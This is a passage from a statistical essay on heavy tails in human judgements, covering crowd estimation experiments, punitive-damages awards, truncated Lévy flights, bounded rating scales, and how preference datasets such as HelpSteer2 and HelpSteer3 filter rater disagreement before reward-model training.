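The 2020 study put the idea to a better test. Its 180 participants, mostly students in Toulouse, answered 32 questions ranging from the number of marbles in a jar to the number of galaxies in the visible universe. This gave 5,760 first estimates. The spread of the answers differed greatly between questions, so Jayles and colleagues now rescaled each question separately. They subtracted the question's median $m$ from each log-estimate and divided by its width $\sigma$, which they redefined as the average distance from the median:

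$$Z = \frac{X-m}{\sigma}.$$

The rescaled estimates closely followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and an exponential tail on each side, with density $\tfrac12 e^{-|z|}$. Cauchy and normal distributions both fitted worse. The result held for hard questions as well as easy ones. Even questions like the total mass of the oceans, which few people have any idea of, didn't produce Cauchy log-estimates. The Cauchy shape reappeared only when estimates from different questions were combined without dividing by each question's width.

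Jayles and colleagues replaced the old theoretical argument with one based on entropy, a measure of how little we assume when we choose a distribution. The Laplace distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given average distance from the median $m$. If we maximize $-\int f \log f$ over densities $f$ while holding $\int f$ and $\int |x-m|\,f$ fixed, $\log f$ must be a constant plus a multiple of $|x-m|$, so $f$ falls exponentially on both sides of $m$. But if we fix the standard deviation instead, the same calculation gives a normal distribution, and the argument doesn't show that either constraint is more natural.

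So the case for the Laplace shape is mainly empirical, and it has held up so far. *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 216 students and 36 questions, half of them new, in which Laplace distributions again fit the estimates well.

### How pooling creates heavy tails

Combining questions of different spread can produce a power law even if no single question has one. Under a Laplace distribution of width $\sigma$, the chance of a log-estimate lying more than $x$ from the median is $e^{-x/\sigma}$. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\sigma$, and suppose that across questions $\lambda$ is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum $\Lambda$. The chance for all the questions together is

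$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\int_0^{\Lambda} e^{-\lambda x}\,d\lambda = \frac{1-e^{-\Lambda x}}{\Lambda x} \approx \frac{1}{\Lambda x},$$

which is a power law with tail index 1, the same as the Cauchy distribution. Any real set of questions has a largest width, so the combined tail must eventually become exponential. But that may happen beyond the most extreme answer in the data.

The same thing can happen with ratings of AI responses. Suppose raters' deviations are normal for every response, with a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of responses and 10 for the other, more divisive 10%. In the pooled data, 6.2% of deviations are larger than 5 and 3.2% are larger than 10. Doubling the distance only halves the chance, as it would with a tail index of about 1. Yet the ratings of each response have a finite variance and can be averaged as usual. Pooling raters who differ in how widely they spread their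 answers has the same effect.

Pooling can't hide a heavy tail in the same way. If a tenth of the responses have a power-law tail with index 1.5, a large deviation is at least a tenth as likely in the pooled data as in those responses, so the pooled tail decays no faster than theirs. A light tail in pooled data is therefore more informative than a heavy one.

One remedy is to divide each item's deviations by that item's own spread, as Jayles and colleagues did. This works with 180 answers per question, but not with the three to five ratings per response in a typical preference dataset. In a sample of $n$ values, no value can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ sample standard deviations from the sample mean. This limit is 1.5 for four raters and 1.8 for five, so small panels look light-tailed after rescaling, no matter how extreme the original judgements were.

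### From the width of the logarithms to a tail index

Separating the questions removes the log-Cauchy tail, but it doesn't make the original estimates light-tailed. An exponential tail in the logarithm is a power-law tail in the estimate itself. Let $b$ be the width in natural logarithms and $M$ the median estimate. For $y$ above $M$,

$$P(E>y) = \tfrac12\,e^{-\log(y/M)/b} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{y}{M}\right)^{-1/b},$$

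so the tail index is $1/b$. A width $\sigma$ in base ten corresponds to $b = 2.303\,\sigma$, which gives

$$a = \frac{0.434}{\sigma}.$$

The variance is therefore infinite if the base-ten width is above 0.217, and the mean is infinite if it is above 0.434. Participants don't have to guess wildly to reach either width. At 0.217, the average participant differs from the median by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction, and at 0.434 by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

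Before their 2020 experiment, Jayles and colleagues used the earlier data to predict the width for each question. The actual widths were larger, and a line fitted to them against the predictions had a slope of about 1.8. The table gives the tail indices calculated from the predicted widths, then from those widths multiplied by 1.8. The second set is approximate because individual questions don't lie exactly on the line.

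| Type of question | Expected width (base ten) | Implied tail index | Index if widths are 1.8 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a picture | 0.114–0.255 | 3.8–1.7 | 2.1–0.9 |
| City populations | 0.176–0.204 | 2.5–2.1 | 1.4–1.2 |
| Facts of daily life | 0.230–0.519 | 1.9–0.8 | 1.0–0.5 |
| Astronomy, biology and geology | 0.447–1.324 | 1.0–0.3 | 0.5–0.2 |
| Three unclassified questions | 0.324–0.908 | 1.3–0.5 | 0.7–0.3 |

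With the expected widths, 19 of the 32 questions have an index below 2, and 11 of those are below 1. With the larger widths, 28 are below 2, and 18 of those are below 1. The four questions that still have a finite variance are about counting marbles and matches, and their indices are just above 2. For the question about the population of Amsterdam, the index would be about 1.2. Halving the typical error of the average would then take a panel roughly 90 times as large, by the rule for stable laws.

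These indices may even be too high for the hardest questions. When the true answer was very large, the distribution of log-estimates fell faster on the low side than on the high side. A single width averages the two sides, so the upper tail, which distorts an average most, is probably heavier than the table suggests.

A more basic doubt is whether the tail is a power law at all, since that requires the log-estimates to fall off exactly exponentially. Jayles and colleagues cite work by Lobo and Yao, who described various sets of estimates and forecasts using densities proportional to $\exp(-|x/s|^n)$. They found values of $n$ between 1 and 1.6, where $n = 1$ gives the Laplace distribution and $n = 2$ the normal. If the logarithm has any $n$ above 1, all moments of the estimate are finite, including the variance. With $n = 1.2$, though, the apparent tail index grows by only about 15% each time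 the log-distance from the median doubles. The 5,760 rescaled estimates could show the shape of the tail only out to about eight widths, and small differences in $n$ are hard to see over that range.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed 54 estimation tasks from four published experiments with 2,885 participants. They tested whether a normal or a lognormal distribution fitted people's first estimates better, and for most tasks the lognormal did. They call this heavy-tailed, although a lognormal distribution has a finite variance. Their test didn't include power laws, so it doesn't contradict the Laplace result, but it shows that skewed estimates are also common outside the Toulouse experiments.

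With a small panel, the choice between these distributions matters less than it seems. Take a lognormal distribution whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5. From the median to about 2.7 standard deviations above it on the log scale, its tail falls more slowly than a power law with index 2, for which doubling a value divides the chance of exceeding it by four. Only one judgement in 290 lies above that range, so a panel of five or even 50 raters will rarely include one, and its average will behave much as if the variance were infinite. Once the panel is large enough, the lognormal average behaves as expected for a finite variance, which never happens under a true power law with an index below 2.

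Almaatouq and colleagues also worked out that when estimates follow a log-Laplace or Pareto distribution, the behaviour of their average changes abruptly at a critical value of the shape parameter. Past that point, estimates are so widely dispersed that a few very large errors dominate the plain average. In a large group, giving one randomly chosen person a fixed share of the influence then has at least a 50% chance of bringing the result closer to the truth.

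All of this evidence comes from factual questions, many of them chosen because people wouldn't know the answer. A rater who compares two chatbot responses can see both and reports a preference. The estimation experiments show that ordinary people can produce tails this heavy on an open scale, but they don't measure how heavy the tails are for preferences.

### Dollar awards without a shared unit

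Punitive damages are a closer parallel, because the people who set them have to express an attitude as an amount. A court awards them on top of compensation to punish the defendant, and in the United States juries often set the sum. For *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten short descriptions, drawn from 28 versions, of injured customers suing a company. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and a second rated how severely the company deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount in dollars.

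To measure how well people agreed, the researchers simulated juries. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They repeated this many times and calculated how strongly one set of 28 verdicts correlated with another, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Scale | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
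| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different ethnic groups ranked the cases almost identically on the punishment scale, so differences in values between social groups don't explain the gap. In dollars, the middle 95% of simulated verdicts for one case ran from $500,000 to $15 million. These verdicts are medians, which are less sensitive to extreme answers than means are. When the researchers used means instead, agreement on the 0-to-6 scales hardly changed, but the dollar awards became even less predictable.

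*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) gives some raw examples, chosen because they are extreme, from a later study of about 3,000 people. In one group, the members' private judgements before discussion were $2 million, $2 million, $2.5 million, $50 million and $100 million. The mean is $31.3 million, more than 12 times the median, and the $100 million judgement alone contributes $20 million of it.

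The researchers attribute the erratic dollar awards to the lack of a shared unit. When psychologists ask people to rate loudness on an open scale, they usually fix a reference point first, called a modulus, for example by saying that a certain sound counts as 5. Without a modulus, each person invents a unit. One person may rate two sounds 200 and 500, while another rates them 10 and 25. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the technical report of the same experiment, likewise describes the erratic awards as a familiar feature of open scales.

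We can write this as $y_{ij} = u_i s_j$, where $s_j$ is the strength of feeling that case $j$ provokes and $u_i$ is the unit of person $i$. If the same people judge every case, the average for case $j$ is $\bar u\,s_j$, so the difference in units multiplies every average by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. In the example, the averages are 105 and 262.5, which preserves the ratio of 2.5. If the first person judges only the first sound and the second only the second, the recorded values are 200 and 25, and the ranking reverses. Preference datasets usually resemble this second arrangement, because different raters judge different responses.

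On this account, any heavy tail could come entirely from the units. If a few people use enormous units, the recorded amounts will have a heavy tail even when everyone feels about equally strongly. The solution would then be to give people a common unit, or to estimate each person's unit and divide their recorded amounts by it.

The experiment doesn't show that the variance is infinite, and its reports don't estimate a tail index. A correlation of 0.42 shows that dollar verdicts are noisy, but a lognormal distribution could also produce that noise. Sunstein and colleagues accept an earlier finding that the logarithms of real punitive awards are almost normally distributed, which would give the awards a finite variance. They add that defendants and plaintiffs "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". A reward model trained on squared errors in dollars also depends on the dollar amounts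 rather than their logarithms.

### What raters would pay for a better response

The dollar judgements that Whitfill and Slocum collected are the most direct evidence on AI responses. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, takes its prompts and response pairs from two public sources. One example with a high value, 6.34, compares a full answer about data structures with a response containing only a spreadsheet error message. An example with a low value, 0.13, compares two accurate answers about the nuclear family, one slightly more formal and informative.

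Only five raters supplied all of the roughly 25,000 judgements. After rescaling each rater's amounts, Whitfill and Slocum plotted the distribution and found a single peak with tails that fell faster than those of a logistic distribution. Logistic tails decay exponentially, so tails that fall faster are lighter than any power law. If they keep falling this fast beyond the observed data, the variance is finite. Because the plot pools all the judgements, a heavy tail in any sizeable share of them should have been visible.

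Whitfill and Slocum describe the amounts as more peaked than a logistic distribution but lighter in the tails. Two symmetric curves with the same variance can differ in this way only if they cross at least three times on each side of the centre, which would be unusual. A sharper peak normally goes with heavier tails further out. The result may therefore depend on the width chosen for the logistic curve, or the plot may leave out the most extreme amounts.

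The rescaling could also have removed some of the tail, because it removes the differences between raters' units, which are the main source of spread in the punitive-damages experiment. It wouldn't remove a heavy tail within one rater's amounts, since dividing them all by a constant doesn't change their tail index. Rescaling does limit how large a value can be, but with about 5,000 amounts per rater, a value could still lie 70 standard deviations out. Even without the rescaling, five people would be too few to show how units vary across a large workforce.

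A spending limit would have a stronger effect, because no amount could exceed the budget and so the variance would be finite. It isn't clear that the raters had such a limit. One figure caption describes the amounts as coming out of a fixed total budget for all prompts. But the instructions quoted in the appendix don't mention a budget, only the most a rater would happily spend, and the conclusion lists fixed budgets as an idea for future work. Even without a formal limit, people may hesitate to name a sum they could never pay.

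Other features of the design probably discouraged extreme answers. The raters earned bonuses for accuracy, which Whitfill and Slocum measured by agreement between raters. For part of the dataset, raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1, the kind of modulus that the punitive-damages jurors lacked. The light tails may therefore reflect a well-designed task as much as a natural limit on how strongly people feel about chatbot responses.

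Squared-error training on the amounts worked reasonably well, as one would expect if the variance is finite. Whitfill and Slocum compared two versions of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. One version used only the raters' choices, and the other fitted the amounts. On judgements held back from training, the second version had a 56% lower mean squared error when predicting the amounts. It favoured the preferred response about as often as the first, 51.6% of the time against 51.1%. Weighting each pair by its amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. If the variance were infinite, a few huge amounts could have dominated both the training and the test. These results are only indirect evidence about the tail, and they varied considerably with the training settings.

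The dataset provides very little evidence about rater disagreement itself. Only one rater gave an amount for each pair in the training data, so the distribution mixes differences between pairs with differences between raters. In a small separate set where several raters judged the same pairs, agreement was about 67%, but that figure doesn't measure how far apart their amounts were.

Whitfill and Slocum don't report a tail index, but the dataset is public, so anyone can estimate one. It would be best to do this separately for each rater and to keep dollar amounts apart from values relative to the reference improvement. The result would describe how one person's amounts vary from pair to pair. Measuring the tail of rater disagreement about a single pair would require several hundred people to put an amount on the same two responses.

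## Does a bounded rating scale remove the problem?

A bounded scale rules out infinite variance, so the square-root rule applies to averaged ratings. But it doesn't make small panels precise. It also changes what the average estimates, because a rater with an extreme view can only record the end point of the scale.

### Why bounded ratings have finite moments

Suppose every rating $X$ lies between $l$ and $u$, and let $B$ be the larger of $|l|$ and $|u|$. Then for every power $k > 0$,

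$$|X|^k \le B^k, \quad\text{so}\quad E|X|^k \le B^k < \infty .$$

Bounded ratings have finite variance, so they can't have a tail index below two, which would make the variance infinite. In fact, they have no tail index at all, because the probability of a rating above the scale's maximum is zero, and a power law never reaches zero. The same is true of a slider from 0 to 100 and a binary vote counted as 0 or 1.

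There is also a limit on how large the variance can be. The product $(X-l)(u-X)$ is never negative. Taking its expected value and rearranging gives, for a mean of $m$,

$$\text{Var}(X) \le (u-m)(m-l) \le \frac{(u-l)^2}{4}.$$

The variance reaches its maximum, a quarter of the squared range, only when half the raters choose each end point. On a scale from 0 to 4, the variance is therefore at most 4 and the standard deviation at most 2. With five independent raters, the standard error of the average is at most $2/\sqrt5$, or 0.89 points. If the mean is 3, the first inequality lowers this limit to 0.77.

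### Five raters are too few, whatever the tails

A standard error of 0.89 is large on a scale with only four points between its ends. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, turns the range of the scale into a limit on the chance of a large error. For $n$ independent ratings and any $t > 0$,

$$P\big(|\bar X_n - m| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{(u-l)^2}\right).$$

For an error of one point on the 0-to-4 scale, the right-hand side is $2e^{-n/8}$. With five raters this is 1.07, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With 30 raters it is 0.047, or about 5%. A 5% bound for an error of half a point requires 119 raters.

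The inequality has to hold for every distribution on the scale, so it often overstates the chance of a large error. Suppose half of all possible raters would give a response 0 and the other half 4. The average from a panel of five then misses the true mean by a point or more 37.5% of the time. With a panel of 30, this happens about 0.5% of the time, well below the 5% limit.

Knowing the variance $V$ helps somewhat. *Concentration-based confidence intervals for U-statistics* (2019) presents a sharper inequality, due to Bercu and colleagues, whose two-sided form is

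$$P\big(|\bar X_n - m| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{3nt^2}{(u-l)^2+2V}\right).$$

At the largest possible variance, this bound is the same as Hoeffding's inequality. If the variance is 1, the bound drops to 1.3% for 30 raters but is still 87% for five.

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) constructs confidence limits that hold for any distribution on a known interval and are tighter than Hoeffding's. Suppose five raters all give a response the top rating of 4. Hoeffding's inequality puts the population mean above 1.81 with 95% confidence, and the newer limit raises this to 2.20. We can check the second figure directly. If the mean is below 2.20, fewer than 55% of raters can give the response a 4, and the chance of drawing five of them in a row is below 5%. So even unanimous top ratings from five raters are compatible with a population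 mean near the middle of the scale, because the panel is so small.

A bounded scale makes the average considerably more reliable for larger panels. With $n$ raters on a 0-to-4 scale, changing one rating moves the average by at most $4/n$, which is 0.8 for five raters and 0.04 for 100. For the average of 100 ratings to be a full point too high, at least 25 raters must give ratings above the true mean. If ratings followed a power law with no upper limit, a single rater could cause the whole error.

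### When the bound is far away

The most serious objection to relying on bounds is that a finite variance guarantees the average will be approximately normally distributed only with enough ratings, and that may take a very large number. If raters can name any amount up to a million dollars and most name less than ten dollars, the variance is finite, but the average from a panel of realistic size will behave much as if there were no limit.

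Physicists call a running sum of draws from a stable law a Lévy flight. Mantegna and Stanley, in *Modeling of Financial Data*, describe a truncated version, which they had introduced to model share prices. Its steps follow a symmetric stable law between $-\ell$ and $\ell$ and never fall outside that range. After a few steps, the centre of the sum's distribution looks like the original stable law, and after many steps it looks normal. They found the same two regimes in the S&P 500 share index between 1984 and 1989. Price changes over intervals from one minute to about 1,000 minutes fitted a stable law with index 1.40 in the centre, and changes over longer intervals moved towards the normal.

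The crossover size is the number of judgements at which the second regime begins. Without a cut-off, the largest of $n$ judgements is typically of order $n^{1/a}\sigma$, where $a$ is the tail index and $\sigma$ the typical spread. While this is far below $\ell$, most panels contain no judgement that the cut-off would affect, and their averages are exactly what they would have been without it. The largest judgement reaches the cut-off when $n$ is of order

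$$\left(\frac{\ell}{\sigma}\right)^{a},$$

so the crossover size grows like the ratio of cut-off to typical spread, raised to the power of the tail index. Doubling the ratio doubles the crossover size for a Cauchy distribution and multiplies it by 2.8 for an index of 1.5.

In *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010) proved limit theorems for soft and hard truncation, letting the cut-off grow with the sample. Truncation is soft if the expected number of affected observations tends to zero, and the sum then has the same stable limit as it would without truncation. Truncation is hard if that number tends to infinity, and the limit is then normal. Their model covers values that move to the cut-off as well as values that taper off just beyond it, so it fits a rating scale on which raters with extreme views choose the end point. A fixed scale always ends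 up in the hard regime as the panel grows. *Effect of truncation on large deviations for heavy-tailed random vectors* (2011) extends the contrast to large errors, whose probabilities under hard truncation behave as they do for light-tailed variables.

### How many judgements are enough?

Using the power law for the crossover size requires a constant. *Cumulant Approach of Arbitrary Truncated Levy Flight* (Vinogradov, 2010) obtains one from the excess kurtosis, which is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution, and averaging $n$ independent judgements divides it by $n$. The average can therefore be close to normal only when $n$ is well above the excess kurtosis of a single judgement.

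For a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, the calculation is short. Its density is $\sigma/[\pi(x^2+\sigma^2)]$, where $\sigma$ is the half-width, the distance from the centre to either quartile. If the cut-off $\ell$ is much larger than $\sigma$, then

$$E[X^2] \approx \frac{2\sigma\ell}{\pi}, \qquad E[X^4] \approx \frac{2\sigma\ell^3}{3\pi}.$$

Dividing the second by the square of the first, and ignoring the 3, gives the condition

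$$n \gg \frac{\pi\,\ell}{6\,\sigma}.$$

This assumes that values beyond the cut-off never occur. A rating scale would instead move them to the cut-off. For a Cauchy distribution, this doubles the variance and quadruples the fourth moment, so the condition stays the same. The approximation is rough for small ratios, so the table includes the exact excess kurtosis.

| Cut-off divided by half-width | Approximate condition: $n$ well above | Exact excess kurtosis, no values beyond the cut-off | Exact excess kurtosis, extreme values at the cut-off |
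|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,236 | 5,234 | 5,234 |

On a 0-to-4 scale with opinion centred on 2 and a half-width of 0.5, the ends of the scale are 4 half-widths from the centre. The crossover size is about 2 judgements at most, so the stable-law regime covers almost no sample sizes. On a 0-to-100 slider with opinion centred on 50 and a half-width of 5, the ends are 10 half-widths away and the crossover size is about 5. But if raters name dollar amounts that typically differ by a dollar or so, and the practical ceiling is $10,000 away, it takes well over 5,000 judgements for the average to be approximately normally distributed.

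The usual standard error, $s/\sqrt n$, is the exact root-mean-square error for any panel size, but before the crossover it overstates the error of a typical panel. With a ratio of 10,000, a single judgement has a standard deviation of about 80 half-widths, so the standard error for 100 raters is about 8 half-widths. Yet about half of all such panels have an average within one half-width of the centre, the same proportion as for single raters. The standard error is large because a few panels have very large errors.

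Other definitions of the crossover size give the same power but different constants. *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process* (Matacz, 1997) defines it as the size at which the standard deviation of the sum equals the cut-off. For the Cauchy case above, this gives $1.57\,\ell/\sigma$, compared with $0.52\,\ell/\sigma$ from the kurtosis. *Truncated Lévy Flights and Weak Ergodicity Breaking* (Figueiredo, Rocha Filho and colleagues, 2012) uses the size at which the stable and normal densities have equally high peaks. This gives $0.41\,\ell/\sigma$ after correcting a sign error in the paper's exponent. The crossover is therefore gradual, and any single figure for it could reasonably be a few times larger or smaller.

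In *Do Financial Returns Have Finite or Infinite Variance?*, Grabchak and Samorodnitsky simulated sums of draws from a symmetric Pareto distribution with index 1.5, a smallest absolute value of 0.5 and a cut-off at 70. The distribution of the sums shifted gradually from stable to normal as the number of draws grew. The stable law fitted sums of 50 draws well, started to diverge at 150 and was visibly wrong at 300. The normal distribution fitted poorly at 100 draws, better at 500 and very well at 1,000, which is roughly eight times the excess kurtosis of a single draw (about 129). The common rule of thumb that 30 observations are enough for a normal approximation would have failed badly here.

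The condition also depends on the shape of the cut-off. Vinogradov found that it becomes six times as demanding if the density decays exponentially on the scale $\ell$ instead of dropping to zero at $\ell$. A slower decay, like $e^{-\sqrt{|x|/\ell}}$, makes it 180 times as demanding. This doesn't affect rating scales, which have hard ends, but it could matter for open-ended amounts, where people may become gradually more reluctant to name larger sums.

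All these figures assume independent judgements. Santini, in *Heteroskedastic Lévy flights*, showed that when the spread stays high or low for a while before changing, the crossover can come orders of magnitude later. Something similar could happen if an analyst averages preference ratings across batches and some batches are much more divisive than others.

Even a short scale can produce averages that are far from normally distributed if opinion is lopsided. Suppose 95% of raters would give a response 4 and 5% would give it 0. The mean is 3.8, but 77% of five-rater panels contain no dissenter and average exactly 4. The individual ratings have an excess kurtosis of 15, so a normal approximation to the average is accurate only with many more than 15 raters. The scale still limits the errors, since one dissenter in a panel of five lowers the average only to 3.2.

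### What the bound costs

A bounded scale makes the average rating stable by not recording how far views extend beyond its end points. Suppose each rater has a preference strength in mind and records it unchanged if it fits on the scale, and otherwise records the nearest end point. Under this rule, which statisticians call clipping, the average approaches the mean of the clipped ratings as the panel grows, and that may differ from the mean of the preference strengths.

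If clipping lowered every response's mean by the same amount, it wouldn't affect the ranking. But it affects responses differently, and it can reverse their order. Take two responses on a 0-to-4 scale:

| Response | What raters have in mind | True mean | What they record | Recorded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% think 4, 10% think −30 | 0.6 | 90% record 4, 10% record 0 | 3.6 |
| B | everyone thinks 3 | 3.0 | everyone records 3 | 3.0 |

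Response A might be a fluent answer that contains a dangerous mistake, which only one rater in ten notices. Response B is much better when judged by how strongly the raters prefer one response to the other, but A wins on the recorded ratings. Adding raters makes a panel more likely to produce this wrong ranking. With five raters per response, about 8% of panels would still rank B first, because they include two or more of the raters who object to A. With 100 raters, fewer than one panel in 100,000 would.

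Raters might instead compress their whole range of feeling to fit the scale, giving harmless alternatives to A a 3 or 4 and reserving 0 for disastrous ones. The average would then estimate the mean of the compressed values, which can also rank responses differently from the original strengths.

A wider scale reduces the bias from clipping but lets in more of the tail. For a Pareto distribution with index $a$ above 1, starting at 1, clipping at $\ell$ lowers the mean by

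$$\int_\ell^\infty x^{-a}\,dx = \frac{\ell^{1-a}}{a-1}.$$

With an index of 1.5, the true mean is 3 and the bias is $2/\sqrt{\ell}$. Making the scale four times as long halves the bias but multiplies the crossover size by eight. The next table combines the bias and the random error into a root-mean-square error, measured from the true mean.

| Upper end of the scale | Bias | Standard deviation of one rating | Error with 5 raters | Error with 100 raters | Error with 10,000 raters |
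|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | −0.50 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 100 | −0.20 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | −0.02 | 19.7 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

For five raters, the shortest scale gives the smallest error, even though it has the largest bias. For 100 raters, scales ending at 16 and 100 give about the same error, and only a very large panel benefits from a scale ending at 10,000. If this distribution is reasonably representative, a short scale is a sensible choice for the panel sizes in public preference datasets.

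Whether the bias is a fault depends on why some judgements are so extreme. If the rater who thinks −30 has spotted a real danger, clipping loses important information. If that rater misread the response or uses an unusually large personal unit, the clipped mean may be closer to what the developer wants. When the tail index is 1 or below, there may be no true mean to compare it with, and the clipped mean depends on where the designer ends the scale. For a Pareto distribution with index 1 and a scale ending at $\ell$, the clipped mean is $1+\log\ell$, which is 2.4 when $\ell$ is 4 and 5.6 when $\ell$ is 100.

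## What does disagreement look like in the rating data used for reward models?

Public rating datasets use bounded scales, so their labels can't have infinite variance. Raters still disagree a lot within those bounds, and dataset builders often remove much of the disagreement before anyone trains on the labels. Only the individual ratings show what people recorded. HelpSteer2 at first contained only mean scores, and its builders added the individual ratings later (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025).

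### How HelpSteer2 turns ratings into a label

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 raters in the United States to score responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three raters scored each response, and if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it. Responses averaged 3.41 raters each, so about one in five needed the additional two.

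The builders kept only the three ratings of each response that agreed most and released their rounded mean as the label. They then dropped responses whose remaining ratings still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. The company that supplied the raters also threw out ratings from people who consistently disagreed with the others. The dataset excludes about half of the ratings collected.

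Suppose the first three HelpSteer2 raters give a response 4, 4 and 1. Their scores span three points, so two more raters score the response and give it 3 and 4. The label is the mean of the three closest ratings, which are all 4s, so it is 4. The plain mean of all five ratings is 3.2. This is a form of trimming, which means discarding some values before taking the mean. An ordinary trimmed mean would drop one value from each end and give 3.67, but the HelpSteer2 rule can drop both values from the same end, as it does here.

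If the two extra raters both give 1, the ratings are 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the label is 1. If the last rater gives 4 instead, the label is 4. That one rating changes the label by three points but the plain mean by only 0.6. So the rule protects a label from a single odd rating but makes it less stable when raters are evenly split.

The two-point limit can't filter out such splits in a panel of five, because any five ratings on this 0-to-4 scale include three within two points of each other. If the middle rating is 2 or less, it and the two below it lie between 0 and 2. If it is 2 or more, it and the two above it lie between 2 and 4. The dropped responses presumably had fewer than five usable ratings, unless the builders applied the limit more strictly, such as by keeping the same three raters for both responses to a prompt.

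### The same filter on comparisons

Nvidia applied almost the same procedure to comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), over 6,400 raters, many with expertise in science, programming or a particular language, judged more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* uses the same scale. For both datasets, Nvidia averaged the three judgements closest to each other, rounded the result and dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two points. It didn't train on pairs with a rounded average of zero.

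Because the scale has no zero, two raters who prefer different responses are at least two points apart, and exactly two apart only if both chose "slightly better". So if three remaining raters disagree about the winner and still pass the filter, their judgements are all 1 or −1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the pair isn't used for training. As a result, the remaining raters all prefer the same response in every pair that is used.

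The full panel may have disagreed much more. Among five raters, at least three always prefer the same response, and those three are never more than two points apart. Judgements of 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3 therefore produce a label of 2, the same as if all five raters had chosen 2. The filter does remove strong disagreements in smaller panels. For example, *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes a pair with judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three are four points apart.

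The filter removed 10% of the pairs in that dataset, and 22% of the rest had an average of zero. In total, about 30% of the pairs were left out of training because raters disagreed about which response was better.

### Datasets that keep more of the disagreement

Several other datasets keep individual judgements without this filter. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four raters for each MultiPref pair have a graduate degree in the relevant field and two are ordinary crowdworkers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, which has larger panels, with 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. Its prompts are open-ended requests with many reasonable answers, so it probably contains more disagreement than ordinary training data.

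Sliders give raters a finer scale. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants rated the responses on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Usually only the person in the conversation rated a response. When several people asked the same question, such as whether God exists, their preferences still differed. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected about nine slider ratings for each of 200 PRISM responses in every format it tested.

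Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a slider from 0 to 100. The ratings are only indirect evidence about reward-model labels, because people rated users' requests rather than a model's responses. But each prompt has enough ratings to show how disagreement about it is distributed.

| Dataset | Scale | Raters per item | Weighted kappa | Treatment of outliers |
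|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0 to 4 | 3–5 | 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end | keeps the closest three, drops wide spreads |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | −3 to 3, no zero | 3–5 | 0.489 at first, 0.878 at the end | same, and drops zero averages for training |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | −3 to 3, no zero | 3–5 | 0.890 at the end | same |
| MultiPref | strong or slight preference, or a tie | 4 | 0.268 | keeps all four |
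| Infinity-Chat | 1 to 5, and comparisons | 25 | not reported | keeps 25 labels per item |
| PRISM | 1 to 100 slider | usually 1 | not reported | keeps individual scores |
| PluriHarms | 0 to 100 slider | 100 | not reported | excluded 8 of 108 people who failed attention checks |

### What the agreement figures mean

Weighted kappa compares how far apart two raters are on the same item with how far apart they would be by chance:

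$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{same}}$ is the mean squared difference between two raters' scores for the same item, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the mean squared difference between scores paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Agreement between raters on helpfulness in HelpSteer2, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as the builders clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept the closest three ratings for each response. Dropping responses whose ratings were still widely spread raised it to 0.791. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better rating, because selecting ratings that agree raises kappa by itself. If five raters each flipped a coin to choose between 0 and 4, at least three would always match, so keeping the closest three would give a kappa of 1.

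*HelpSteer2-Preference* measures this effect more cleanly. The raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Filtering alone raised it to 0.843, and also removing comparisons that averaged zero raised it to 0.878, although no rater changed a judgement. A kappa near 0.9 in a filtered dataset is therefore weak evidence that the raters originally agreed.

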